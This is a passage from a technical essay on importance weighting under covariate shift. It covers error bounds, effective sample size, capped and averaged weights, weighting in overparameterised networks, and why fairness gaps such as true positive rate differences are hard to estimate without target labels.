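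$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \to N(0,\; A^{-1} B A^{-1})$$

$$A = E_{\text{source}}[w\,hh^\top], \qquad B = E_{\text{source}}[w^2\,(b^2 + \sigma^2)\,hh^\top]$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in y, and b(x) is the gap at x between the true average outcome and the best linear fit. A contains the weights once, so it equals the matrix that target data would give. B contains them squared, which causes the extra variance.

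Consider one normal covariate with its mean shifted by Δ, and suppose that the true relation is a straight line, so that b = 0. The formula then gives these average excess errors on the target:

- 2σ²/n for a line fitted to labelled target records
- (2 + Δ²)σ²/n for an unweighted line fitted to source records
- exp(Δ²)(2 + Δ²)σ²/n for a weighted line fitted to source records

Weighting multiplies the excess error by exactly the second moment of the weights. With Δ = 2, σ = 1 and 1,000 records, it rises from 0.006 to 0.33. This doesn't benefit the lender, because the unweighted line was already correct on average.

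If the true relation is curved, b² also enters B. The records with the largest weights lie far out in the tail of the source distribution, where a straight line may fit badly, so a large gap between the line and the true relation can coincide with a large squared weight. But when the relation is curved, an unweighted fit has an error that more source data cannot remove, so a noisy weighted fit may still be better.

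Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, describe the same problem for classifiers. The records with large weights vary greatly between random samples, so the fitted models do too. The models also tend to be too confident on the target, since a model can often fit a few heavily weighted records almost perfectly.

### What Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved

The least-squares formula applies to one kind of model and to large samples. Cortes and colleagues (2010) prove guarantees for samples of any size and any loss between 0 and 1, again assuming the weights are known.

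Suppose first that no weight exceeds M. For a fixed classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_{\text{source}}[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where R̂_w is the weighted average loss. To cover every classifier in a finite set H at once, add log|H| to each log(1/δ).

In large samples, the second moment of the weights matters more than the largest weight, because the largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, while the second moment appears in a term that shrinks more slowly. With 10,000 records, a largest weight of 50, a second moment of 3 and 95% confidence, this bound allows an error of 0.05, while a cruder bound that uses only the largest weight allows 0.68.

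A lower bound shows that the second moment has to appear. Suppose the set of classifiers includes one that is wrong about everybody, and n is at least M²/Var(w). Then, with a small fixed probability that does not depend on n,

$$\sup_{h \in H} \left|R(h) - \hat R_w(h)\right| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{source}}[w^2]-1}{4n}}$$

This is weaker evidence of instability than it may seem, because the guaranteed probability is far below 1% and the proof relies on the classifier that is always wrong. That classifier's weighted loss is the average weight in the sample. Dividing by the total weight would make its estimated loss exactly 1, which is correct, so the proof does not carry over to normalised weights. Other functions cause similar problems for normalised weights, but Cortes and colleagues show that the normalised and unnormalised versions stay close when the second moment is finite.

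If the weights have no upper bound, the first guarantee is empty. Their main result replaces it with one that needs only a finite second moment and no weights equal to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{E_{\text{source}}[w^2]}\,\left(\frac{p\,\log(2en/p) + \log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

where p, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the set is.

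The bound shrinks like n^(−3/8), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) trace the exponent to a simplification in the proof. The proof divides each classifier's error by the square root of its second moment, much like a z-score, which gives a threshold of the form ε√(1 − ½ log ε). Cortes and colleagues replace this with the larger but simpler ε^(3/4), which leads to the exponent 3/8. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) keeps the logarithm and gets n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. So unbounded weights don't force a slower rate as long as the second moment is finite. Ge and colleagues point out that this is still slower than their own rate of 1/n, but their rate applies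 to well-specified models.

The 2010 guarantee can be weak even with 10,000 records. If p = 10 and the mean of a single normal covariate has moved by one standard deviation, the bound at 95% confidence allows an error of 0.67, for a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 2.6 million records. Bounds like this are usually far from tight, so we can use them to identify which features of the shift matter, but not to predict how well a particular classifier will do.

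### When the source is narrower than the target

The second moment can also be infinite. Let both populations be normal with standard deviations σ_S in the source and σ_T in the target, and write r = σ_S/σ_T. The second moment is the integral of the squared target density divided by the source density. Far from the centre, that quotient behaves like

$$\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{\sigma_T^2} + \frac{x^2}{2\sigma_S^2}\right)$$

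Suppose the source and target are Gaussian, and let r be the source's standard deviation divided by the target's. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the negative term in the integral's exponent is larger than the positive one, which requires r > 1/√2, or about 0.71. For equal means, the second moment is then r²/√(2r² − 1). At smaller values of r, or at the threshold itself, it is infinite.

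| Shift between normal populations | Largest weight | Second moment | 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0.05 standard deviations apart | unbounded | 1.0025 | 998 |
| Means 1 apart | unbounded | 2.7 | 368 |
| Means 2 apart | unbounded | 55 | 18 |
| 20 covariates, each 0.5 apart | unbounded | 148 | 7 |
| Source spread twice the target's | 2 | 1.5 | 661 |
| Source spread 0.75 of the target's | unbounded | 1.6 | 629 |
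| Source spread 0.70 of the target's | unbounded | infinite | undefined |

When the source distribution is too narrow, it has very few records of people in the target's tails, and those few must represent everyone there. A source that is too wide does limited harm because it only includes extra records of people who are rare in the target.

Cortes and colleagues describe what happens when the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target has a standard deviation of 10. In a sample of n records, the most extreme point lies at about √(2 log n), and its weight is on the order of n^0.99. The weights should sum to about n, so a few extreme points dominate the rest.

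For other values of r, the same calculation gives a largest weight of order n^(1 − r²), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the second moment is infinite, the error in the total weight is about as large as the largest weight, so dividing by n gives an error in the average weight of order n^(−r²). At r = 0.70 this is n^(−0.49), close to the usual n^(−0.5). At r = 0.3 it is n^(−0.09), and halving the error would take about 2,200 times as much data.

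So the decline that starts at 0.71 is gradual. Sanz-Alonso (2016) similarly notes in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that an infinite second moment makes the mean squared error infinite, but the average absolute error may still be moderate.

A simulation by Cortes and colleagues compares two values of r on opposite sides of the threshold. Points in the plane are positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The source and target populations are each an even mixture of two round normal clouds. One cloud is centred at the origin in both populations, and the other is centred at (2, 0) in the source and (0, 2) in the target. The learner considers only straight lines tangent to the circle and picks the one with the lowest weighted error.

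With r = 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew, and learning succeeded. With r = 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied a lot between the 40 runs. The weights were exact, so errors in estimating them cannot explain the failure at r = 0.3. (The paper's text inverts the ratio in one place, but the caption and the theory both put the source's spread in the numerator.)

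### A typical sample is not an average one

The second moment of the weights is an average over all possible records, including very rare ones with enormous weights. In the example with twenty covariates, half of it comes from records with weights above 1,800, which make up about four in a million source records. A sample of 1,000 will almost never contain one. The largest weight in the sample will be around 115, and the effective sample size computed from the sample's weights will usually be in the tens, not the 7 implied by the second moment.

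The estimate is often steadier than the variance suggests, but it usually errs in the same direction. About a sixth of the target population has a weight above 115. A typical sample has hardly anyone like them, so the lender learns almost nothing about them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that the variance is a poor guide to how many records are needed. They find that it takes about exp(L) records for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s is the typical amount by which log w varies among target people, then exp(L + O(s)) records are enough, but with only exp(L − O(s)) the estimates for some functions will be badly wrong.

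For normal covariates with equal variances, L is Δ²/2, which is half the exponent in the second moment. With k independent covariates, each shifted by half a standard deviation, the required sample is about exp(k/8) records instead of exp(k/4), and s is √k/2. The difference is enormous for very large k, but with twenty covariates L is 2.5 and s is 2.2, so the theorem is too imprecise to reliably separate a requirement of 12 records from one of 148. Under either formula, the required sample grows exponentially with the number of shifted covariates.

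A sample size n well above the second moment still guarantees accurate estimates of any bounded function, such as the share of mistakes. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews the bounds on bias and mean squared error that establish this.

Estimating rare events takes more data. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for them, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) develops further. The theorem replaces L with the divergence between the source and the part of the target where the event occurs, which adds log(1/q) to the exponent for an event with target probability q. If 1% of target applicants are self-employed women who default, estimating that share with a small relative error takes about 100 times exp(L′) records, where L′ is the average of log w among those women.

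The problem is also hard to detect from the source sample alone. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated a shift equivalent to the hundred yes-or-no covariates above, using up to a million records to estimate a quantity whose true value was 1. The standard error estimated from the data stayed fairly small throughout, giving a false impression of accuracy, because a sample without the heavy records looks well balanced. They prove that this can happen for any pair of distributions, although the sample sizes in the proof are unrealistically large. The usual estimate of effective sample size has a similar weakness because it also depends on the squared weights that happen to be in the sample.

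One suggested check is to average the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and to trust the estimate only if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. A small share is necessary for accuracy but not always sufficient. Suppose half of the target belongs to one type of person who is extremely rare in the source. Until that type appears in the sample, every record has the same weight of ½, so the largest share can be small even though the sample misses half of the target.

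The lender has a sample of unlabelled people from the target, which Chatterjee and Diaconis do not assume. The second moment of the weights equals the average weight of target people, so the lender can estimate it by applying the known weight function to that sample. In the example with twenty covariates, about six out of 500 target applicants would have weights above 1,800, compared with four in a million source records.

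### Is weighting brittle under mild shift?

Rezaei and colleagues call importance weighting "brittle" and say it lacks guarantees for finite samples even under seemingly benign shifts. They cite the 2010 paper for the condition that E_target[w] must be finite, and give two normal distributions with equal variances and slightly different means as an example that supposedly violates it.

This example is wrong. E_target[w] is the second moment, which equals exp(Δ²) here and is finite however far apart the means are. Such distributions violate only the stronger condition that the weights are bounded, which the main theorem of Cortes and colleagues does not require.

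Almost the same example in Shalizi's notes leads to the opposite conclusion. When the means are 0.05 standard deviations apart, the weights are unbounded, but the huge ones belong to people who are extremely improbable in both populations. A record would have to lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean to have a weight of 2. The second moment of the weights is 1.0025, so weighting reduces the lender's effective sample size by about a quarter of one percent.

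Liu and Ziebart, who also co-wrote the later paper, described the condition correctly in 2014. Their examples violate it because the target has "fatter tails" than the source in some directions. Normal distributions violate it only if the target variance is at least twice the source variance in some direction.

The claim that weighted training is brittle is therefore false for the shift that Rezaei and colleagues chose. If the mean of one covariate moves by half a standard deviation, exact weights reduce the lender's effective sample by 22%, and the 2010 theorem applies.

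However, weighted training is unstable under some other shifts that look benign. If twenty covariates each move by half a standard deviation, 1,000 records become equivalent to about 7, although the weights' second moment is finite and the theorem still applies. If the source has 30% less spread than the target in a single covariate, the theorem gives no guarantee, but weighting may still work tolerably well. In practice, whether the second moment is finite therefore matters less than how large it is compared with the number of records. A lender can reduce it by capping the largest weights or averaging them within quantiles, but the weighted loss is then no longer correct on average.

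## Do capped weights, shrunken weights or neural networks remove the instability?

Capping or shrinking the importance weights reduces the instability, but the weighted sample then represents a population somewhere between the source and the target. In large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, the importance weights gradually stop affecting the result, which removes both the noise from weighting and the correction for covariate shift.

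Suppose the lender replaces the exact weight w with some other weight u. For a fixed classifier whose loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1, the weighted average loss then has a mean squared error of at most

$$\big(E_{\text{source}}[(u-w)\,\ell]\big)^2 + \frac{E_{\text{source}}[u^2]}{n}$$

The first term is the squared bias, which more data cannot reduce. The second term is an upper bound on the variance. Exact weights make the first term zero, and equal weights make the second as small as possible.

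### Four changes to the weights

Capping sets u = min(w, θ) for some limit θ. This always lowers the estimated loss, because it discards part of the loss from people whose weight exceeds θ. These people are probably among the hardest to classify.

Normalising divides each weight by the average weight in the sample:

$$u_i = \frac{w_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j}$$

Normalising the weights does not stabilise training, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the same classifier with the lowest weighted loss unless the training objective also includes a penalty. Normalising does help when measuring a loss. Cortes and colleagues describe a target whose mean is so far from the source's that nearly every weight in a typical sample is close to zero. The estimated shares of mistakes and correct predictions are then both close to zero. Normalised weights make the two shares add up to 1,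 but a single record usually dominates both.

Quantile averaging sorts the source records by weight, splits them into groups of equal size and gives each record the average weight of its group. The total weight stays the same, and the second moment of the weights falls by their average within-group variance. The bias is the average within-group covariance between weight and loss, so it is small if heavily weighted records are no harder to classify than others in their group. The method ranges from unweighted training, with a single group, to full weighting, with one group per record.

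Partial weighting uses u = w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. For a normal covariate whose mean shifts by Δ standard deviations, w^λ is proportional to the exact weight for a shift of only λΔ. The second moment of the normalised weights falls from exp(Δ²) to exp(λ²Δ²).

The earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², where the means are two standard deviations apart, shows how large the bias and variance can be.

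| Weights | Target error with unlimited data | 1,000 records are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 1,000 |
| Partial, λ = ½ | 7.0 | 368 |
| Averaged within ten quantile groups | 4.7 | 167 |
| Capped at 10 | 4.0 | 154 |
| Full | 2.0 | 18 |

Capping works well here, even though it affects many people. Only 1.6% of the source has a weight above 10, but 44% of the target does, and capping reduces this group's share of the total weight to 22%. With enough data, full weighting gives the best line, but with 1,000 records the other corrections may well do better.

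Capping did worse than quantile weights when Cortes and colleagues returned to their circle task, with exact weights and the source's spread at 0.75 of the target's. Quantile weights, with the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, converged faster than full weights. Capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance fell. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. This single simulated task doesn't establish that quantile weights are better in general.

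Each of these methods except normalising has a setting to choose: θ, the number of groups or λ. Cortes and colleagues propose choosing u to minimise

$$E_{\text{source}}|w-u| + \gamma\sqrt{E_{\text{source}}[u^2]}$$

but this only replaces the choice of u with a choice of γ. A lender without target labels can compare settings by importance-weighted cross-validation. However, that uses the full weights, so the comparison is noisiest when the lender most needs it.

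### Averaging weighted and unweighted models

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single λ. They fit least-squares models at eleven values of λ from 0 to 1 and average the predictions, giving model m a share ω_m. The shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\big(\hat f_\omega(x'_j) - \hat f_{\text{full}}(x'_j)\big)^2 + \varphi\sum_m \omega_m c_m$$

Here f̂_ω is the averaged prediction, f̂_full is the fully weighted model's prediction, and c_m is the estimated covariance between the predictions of model m and those of the fully weighted model. The first term keeps the average close to the fully weighted model, which is noisy but nearly unbiased. The second term favours models that share less of that noise. When φ = 2, the criterion is a nearly unbiased estimate of the target error, up to a constant. A larger φ moves the average towards the unweighted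 model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model is misspecified, the error of their average approaches that of the best possible average of the same models. They also prove that if the model is well-specified and φ grows with the sample, the shares concentrate near λ = 0, as they should. Both results are for linear least squares and assume that the density ratio has an upper bound. The simulations also meet this condition, because the source has 1.5 times the target's spread in every covariate. They therefore don't test the method on a source too narrow for the ratio to be bounded.

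They also predicted the birth weights of babies born in the United States in 2024, using records of births in 2016. With 100 labelled records, the averaged model's mean squared error was on average 0.0022 square kilograms higher than that of the best method in each run. The gap was 0.0026 for unweighted least squares and 0.0035 for full weighting. Capping the importance weights at their 90th percentile barely improved on full weighting. Unweighted least squares beat both capped and full weighting at all four sample sizes, from 50 to 200 records, so here weighting added more error through variance than it removed through bias. The differences are small, but they suggest that a lender should always include an unweighted model in the comparison.

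### When only the group proportions change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a simpler shift, in which the groups' shares of the population change but P(X, Y | A) stays the same. This is a special case of covariate shift, with one weight per group. The shift does not change a fixed classifier's true positive rate in either group, but it can change which classifier has the lowest overall error.

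Let π_S be the minority's share of the training data, π_T its share of the target, and λ its share of the total training weight. Unweighted training has λ = π_S, and full weighting has λ = π_T. With n₁ minority records and n₀ majority records, the expected excess target loss is at most

$$C_{\text{bias}}(\lambda-\pi_T)^2 + C_{\text{var}}\,V(\lambda), \quad \text{where } V(\lambda) = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}+\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1}$$

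C_bias depends on how differently the two groups would shift the model away from its best fit to the target, and it is zero if the same model is best for both groups. C_var depends on how strongly a single record can affect the fit.

Suppose the minority is 10% of 1,000 training cases and 30% of the target. With full weighting, V(λ) is 0.7²/900 + 0.3²/100 = 0.00144. With no weighting, it is 0.9²/900 + 0.1²/100 = 0.00100. Tripling the minority's share raises the variance term by 44%, a small increase compared with that from a shift in twenty covariates.

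The bound is quadratic in λ, so it has a single minimum:

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_T + \gamma\,\pi_S, \qquad \gamma = \frac{C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0+1/n_1)}{C_{\text{bias}}+C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0+1/n_1)}$$

If C_var is 100 times C_bias in the example, γ is 0.53 and the best share for the minority is 0.19, about halfway between the two proportions. The bound is then 0.121 in units of C_bias, compared with 0.144 for full weighting and 0.140 for no weighting. If the two constants are equal, γ is 0.01 and almost full weighting is best. As both groups grow, γ goes to zero.

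This λ minimises an upper bound on the error but may not minimise the error itself. The proof also drops a term that depends on the slope of the target loss at the λ-weighted optimum, and this slope is generally not zero when λ differs from π_T. The formula is therefore best treated as an approximation. In practice, Asiaee and Aryan choose γ by cross-validation.

One test of shrunken weights used census data to predict high incomes, with women making up 1% of the training data and 50% of the target data. With 500 training records, accuracy was 81.3% with full weighting, 82.3% with shrunken weights and 82.1% with no weights. Shrinking the weights avoided the loss of accuracy caused by full weighting, but it hardly improved on ignoring the shift.

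Asiaee and Aryan also warn that the wrong proportions can distort comparisons between fair and unconstrained classifiers. A fairness constraint often gives the minority more influence on the model, as a larger λ would. If the minority is underrepresented in the training data, the constraint can partly correct the proportions by accident. Let λ_fair be the minority share that the constraint effectively produces, and Δ_fair the constraint's real cost in accuracy. Ignoring variance, the constraint seems to improve on unweighted training when

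$$C_{\text{bias}}(\lambda_{\text{fair}}-\pi_T)^2 + \Delta_{\text{fair}} < C_{\text{bias}}(\pi_S-\pi_T)^2$$

They therefore recommend correcting the proportions first, then measuring how much the fairness constraint reduces performance relative to the corrected model. The inequality relies on a constraint acting like a change in λ, which is roughly true at best.

The demonstration uses 1,000 records, with women making up 5% of the training data and 50% of the target. The unweighted model was 74.8% accurate, a model constrained to satisfy demographic parity was 76.2% accurate, and an unconstrained model with shrunken weights was 77.5% accurate. The constraint seems to raise accuracy by 1.4 points when compared with the unweighted model, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points when compared with the model with shrunken weights. But 74.8% is hard to reconcile with the test above, where an unweighted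 model trained on 1,000 records from the same dataset reached 82.3% with only 1% women. In the main experiment, with 10% women, the model with both shrunken weights and the constraint reached 78.5%, well below the unweighted model's 82.8%. The warning is sound in principle, but these results are weak evidence that the problem is common.

### Weighting in fewer dimensions

In the example with twenty shifted covariates, many of them may have nothing to do with repayment. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network R on source labels to condense p covariates into d features. They then estimate the density ratio of the features and fit a weighted classifier to them. The new weight is an average of the old ones:

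$$w_R(u) = E_{\text{source}}[\,w(X) \mid R(X)=u\,]$$

Quantile averaging gives the same weight to people whose weights were already similar. Here people get the same weight if they have the same features, and this causes no bias as long as R keeps all the information about Y that the covariates contain:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid R(X))$$

For a classifier that uses only R(X), the variance of the weighted loss on one record then falls by

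$$E_{\text{source}}\big[\ell^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w \mid R(X))\big]$$

If only two of the twenty covariates affect repayment and R keeps just those two, the second moment drops from 148 to 1.65. The effective sample size of 1,000 records then rises from about 7 to about 607.

Estimating the weights also becomes easier. If the functions to be learned are equally smooth before and after the reduction, and the labelled and unlabelled samples grow together, the upper bound on the excess target loss improves, apart from logarithmic factors, from

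$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)} \quad\text{to}\quad n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where β measures smoothness. With β = 1, twenty covariates and two features, the exponent changes from −1/22 to −1/4. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of about 4 million times. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller, and learning R requires a separate set of labelled records.

The requirement on R is strict. If R leaves out an applicant's debts, and target applicants have more debt than source applicants with the same R, they will repay less often than those source applicants, and no weight based on R can correct this. Jiao and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift and overlap, a representation that keeps all the information about Y in the source also does so in the target. A lender can therefore use source labels to check whether R has lost information, although some kinds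 of applicants will have few source records.

The theorem behind the faster rate assumes that the learned representation meets the requirement exactly. Jiao and colleagues also analyse a simple model that doesn't need this assumption, because the outcome depends on one covariate and R only has to identify it. The probability of picking the wrong covariate falls exponentially with the number of records used to learn R. In this model, each covariate x lies between 0 and 1 and contributes a factor 1 + τ(2x − 1) to the density ratio. With the original weights, each irrelevant covariate multiplies the main part of the error by 1 + τ²/3, so nineteen of them with τ = ½ multiply it by 4.6. Weighting in the learned features avoids this increase.

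Fairness metrics also depend on group membership, which R can discard even if it keeps everything relevant to repayment, for instance when women and men with the same features repay at the same rate. The new weights then correct the overall loss but generally not the true positive rate within a group, because the share of each group among people with the same features can differ between source and target. A lender who wants rates by group has to keep A in the representation or compute separate weights for each group.

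On six simulated and real datasets, Jiao and colleagues' method was more accurate than three variants: the same representation with the original weights, the same representation without weights, and weighting with no representation. On a blood donation dataset, it reached 74.4%, compared with 66.0%, 63.0% and 50.6% for the variants. These experiments also used partial weighting, so they don't test the unbiased version in the theory. On photographs of objects, with networks already trained on a large image collection, the method was 10 to 17 percentage points less accurate than ordinary unweighted training in three of four transfers between photo sources. The photographs may not satisfy covariate shift, but the result suggests that a good existing representation can matter more than the weights.

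### Networks that fit every training record

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other (*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, 2019). Early in training, the networks favoured the heavier class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images they labelled as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights. This held even when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. The mislabelled data is closer to lending data, where similar applicants can have different outcomes.

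A linear classifier shows why the effect fades. Let m_i be the distance of record i from the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, and let ‖θ‖ be the size of the parameters. Once a record is well on the correct side, its log loss is close to exp(−‖θ‖m_i), so its weighted loss is about

$$w_i\,e^{-\|\theta\| m_i} = \exp\left(-\|\theta\|\left(m_i - \frac{\log w_i}{\|\theta\|}\right)\right)$$

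A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as moving the record closer to the boundary by 5.5/‖θ‖. When every record is on the correct side, training can always lower the loss by making the parameters larger. As ‖θ‖ grows, the effect of the weight shrinks toward zero. The boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest records of both classes, so its position depends on where those records are and not on their weights.

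Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for any weights between two positive limits, 1/M and M. For linear classifiers, the distance between the direction of the parameters after t training steps and its final value is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n + D(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

where γ* is the largest achievable distance from the boundary to the nearest record. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normalised weights and a distribution p* concentrated on the nearest records. The weights affect how fast training converges but not where it ends up. Convergence is very slow, because halving this bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove a similar result about the distance to the boundary, assuming a vanishingly small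 penalty on the parameters and no bias terms. If the model cannot separate the training data, the weights do affect the final fit, as they do for a straight line fitted to a curve.

Weights can therefore still matter if engineers stop training a network early. Byrd and Lipton found that the language model BERT needed more than 100 passes through the data before its predictions settled under extreme weights, while engineers typically fine-tune it for three or four. An L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, also restored some of the weights' effect, because it stops ‖θ‖ from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and doesn't limit ‖θ‖, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored some of it, for reasons that remain unclear.

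None of this gives the lender a reliable correction. A record's influence now depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty as well as on its weight. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger penalty may not improve predictions, because it also changes the distance between the boundary and the records. Removing records from one class did change the networks' predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, so selecting records in proportion to their weights may work better than weighting the loss. But selection discards records, and few would remain under a large shift.

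These experiments weighted whole classes, which corrects for label shift. The theory of Xu and colleagues does not depend on where the weights come from, so the same fading should occur with weights for covariate shift. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), tried to test this with networks that sorted images into animals and vehicles after the mix within each class had changed. All three models, including one trained without any shift, were right only about 50% of the time, so the test cannot be used to judge weighting. The replication did confirm that class weights lose their effect, here after about 230 passes. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect when the classes were the same size, but not when one was much smaller than the other.

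Even if the weights have no effect on the trained network, the lender still needs them to measure the network's performance on the target. Xu and colleagues prove that a network's target error is bounded by a weighted count of source records on or near the wrong side of the boundary, plus a term proportional to the square root of E_source[w²]/n. The second moment of the weights therefore still limits what the lender can learn about the target from source labels, including each group's true positive rate.

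## Why is fairness harder to estimate than accuracy when target labels are missing?

Fairness is harder to estimate than accuracy because measures such as equal opportunity use the label to determine who is counted, as well as whether a prediction was right. Missing target labels alone don't explain the difference, since statisticians designed importance weighting for that case, and it recovers the target error rate using labels only from the source. Accuracy is an average over everyone, whereas the true positive rate used in equal opportunity is an average over positives, the people whose outcome is 1. The lender can't identify the positives in the target, so it has to rely on those among its source records, where a minority group may have only a few dozen.

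Rezaei and colleagues conjectured that weighting for fair prediction "may suffer from a similar issue" to weighting for accuracy. A short calculation shows that it does, and that a fairness gap can be many times noisier than an error rate computed from the same records.

### The true positive rate as a ratio

Let T_a be the true positive rate of group a in the target. Applying the importance-weighting identity to the top and the bottom of the fraction gives

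$$T_a = \frac{E_{\text{target}}[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y\hat Y]}{E_{\text{target}}[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y]} = \frac{E_{\text{source}}[w\,\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y\hat Y]}{E_{\text{source}}[w\,\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y]}$$

where 1(A = a) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The estimate replaces both averages with sums over the group's source positives:

$$\hat T_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a,\,y_i=1} w_i\,\hat y_i}{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a,\,y_i=1} w_i}$$

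*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same identity for a whole target population, under covariate shift and overlap. (In medicine, the true positive rate is called sensitivity.) The identity is essentially the same when restricted to one group. For group B in the worked example, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, the ratio is 0.63, as found earlier.

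The error of the estimate is also a ratio, with both sums again running over the group's source positives:

$$\hat T_a - T_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\hat y_i - T_a)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In a large sample the bottom hardly varies, so nearly all the noise comes from the top. With n_a positives from the group, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_a) \approx \frac{1}{n_a}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{source}}[w^2(\hat Y - T_a)^2 \mid Y=1, A=a]}{\left(E_{\text{source}}[w \mid Y=1, A=a]\right)^2}$$

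If the classifier's decisions are unrelated to the weights among these people, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_a) \approx \frac{T_a(1-T_a)\,m_a}{n_a}$$

where m_a is the second moment of the weights after rescaling them to average 1 among the group's positives. So the familiar penalty for weighting reappears, but it now divides n_a instead of n.

The simplification can understate the standard error. For 1,000 source applicants from group B, it gives 0.023, while the full formula gives 0.026. In that example, the refused repayers are the ones with the large weights, so decisions and weights are related.

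### Forty patients

Suppose a hospital has labelled records of 2,000 source patients. One tenth belong to a minority group, and 20% of each group are ill. The classifier flags 70% of the ill and 17.5% of the healthy, so it misclassifies 20% of patients. The second moment of the importance weights is 2.7 in every subgroup, as it would be if the mean of one normally distributed covariate had shifted by one standard deviation.

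| Quantity to estimate | Source patients it uses | Worth after weighting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 2,000 | 741 | 0.015 |
| Minority's error rate | 200 | 74 | 0.046 |
| Minority's false positive rate | 160 | 59 | 0.049 |
| Minority's true positive rate | 40 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 40 and 360 | 15 and 133 | 0.13 |

The last row adds the two groups' variances because the groups are separate samples, and almost all of the total comes from the minority group. A 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.25 to either side, so the hospital could not distinguish a gap of 0.17, the size that appeared in the lending example, from no gap. It would need about 146,000 source patients to estimate the gap as precisely as it can estimate the error rate with 2,000.

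Without weights, the standard errors would be 0.009 for the error rate and 0.076 for the gap. Weighting multiplies both by 1.6, the square root of 2.7, so the gap is noisier than the error rate mainly because there are few ill minority patients. An ordinary audit would have the same problem, but the auditor could label more patients from the population of interest. Here the hospital has no target labels, and more unlabelled target patients would not add any positives to the weighted sum.

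The calculation assumes that the weights are exact, that the classifier was fixed in advance using other records, and that being flagged is unrelated to a patient's importance weight. Fifteen effective patients are too few for a normal approximation to be accurate, so the interval of ±0.25 is only a rough guide. Which group is scarce depends on the application. Most loan applicants repay, so the minority's defaulters are scarce, and the false positive rate is the noisier of the two rates in equalized odds.

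The assumption that every subgroup has the same second moment is more doubtful than the others. If only the minority's covariates shift, as in the asymmetric covariate shift described by Havaldar and colleagues, the second moment over all patients is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 1.17, and the 2,000 records have an effective sample size of about 1,700. The standard error of the overall error rate drops to 0.010, but that of the gap is still 0.12. If the minority's covariate moved by two standard deviations, the overall effective sample size would still be about 310, while that of the 40 ill minority patients would be less than one. An overall effective sample size is therefore nearly useless as a check on fairness, and the hospital has to compute it separately for each combination of group and label.

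### Training to satisfy a noisy constraint

Fair training makes the problem worse because it uses the estimated gap to choose the classifier. The usual method minimises the loss while keeping the estimated gap within a set tolerance. If greater fairness reduces accuracy, the chosen classifier has an estimated gap equal to the tolerance, and its true gap differs from the tolerance by the estimation error.

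*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) analyzes classifiers trained under a single smooth constraint that affects the solution. In large samples, the constraint's true value for the trained classifier is normally distributed around the limit, with the same variance as an estimate for a fixed classifier. The trained classifier therefore violates the true constraint about half the time, and more data makes the violations smaller but not rarer. Experiments on census data confirmed this: about half of the income classifiers trained under a demographic parity constraint violated it on test data.

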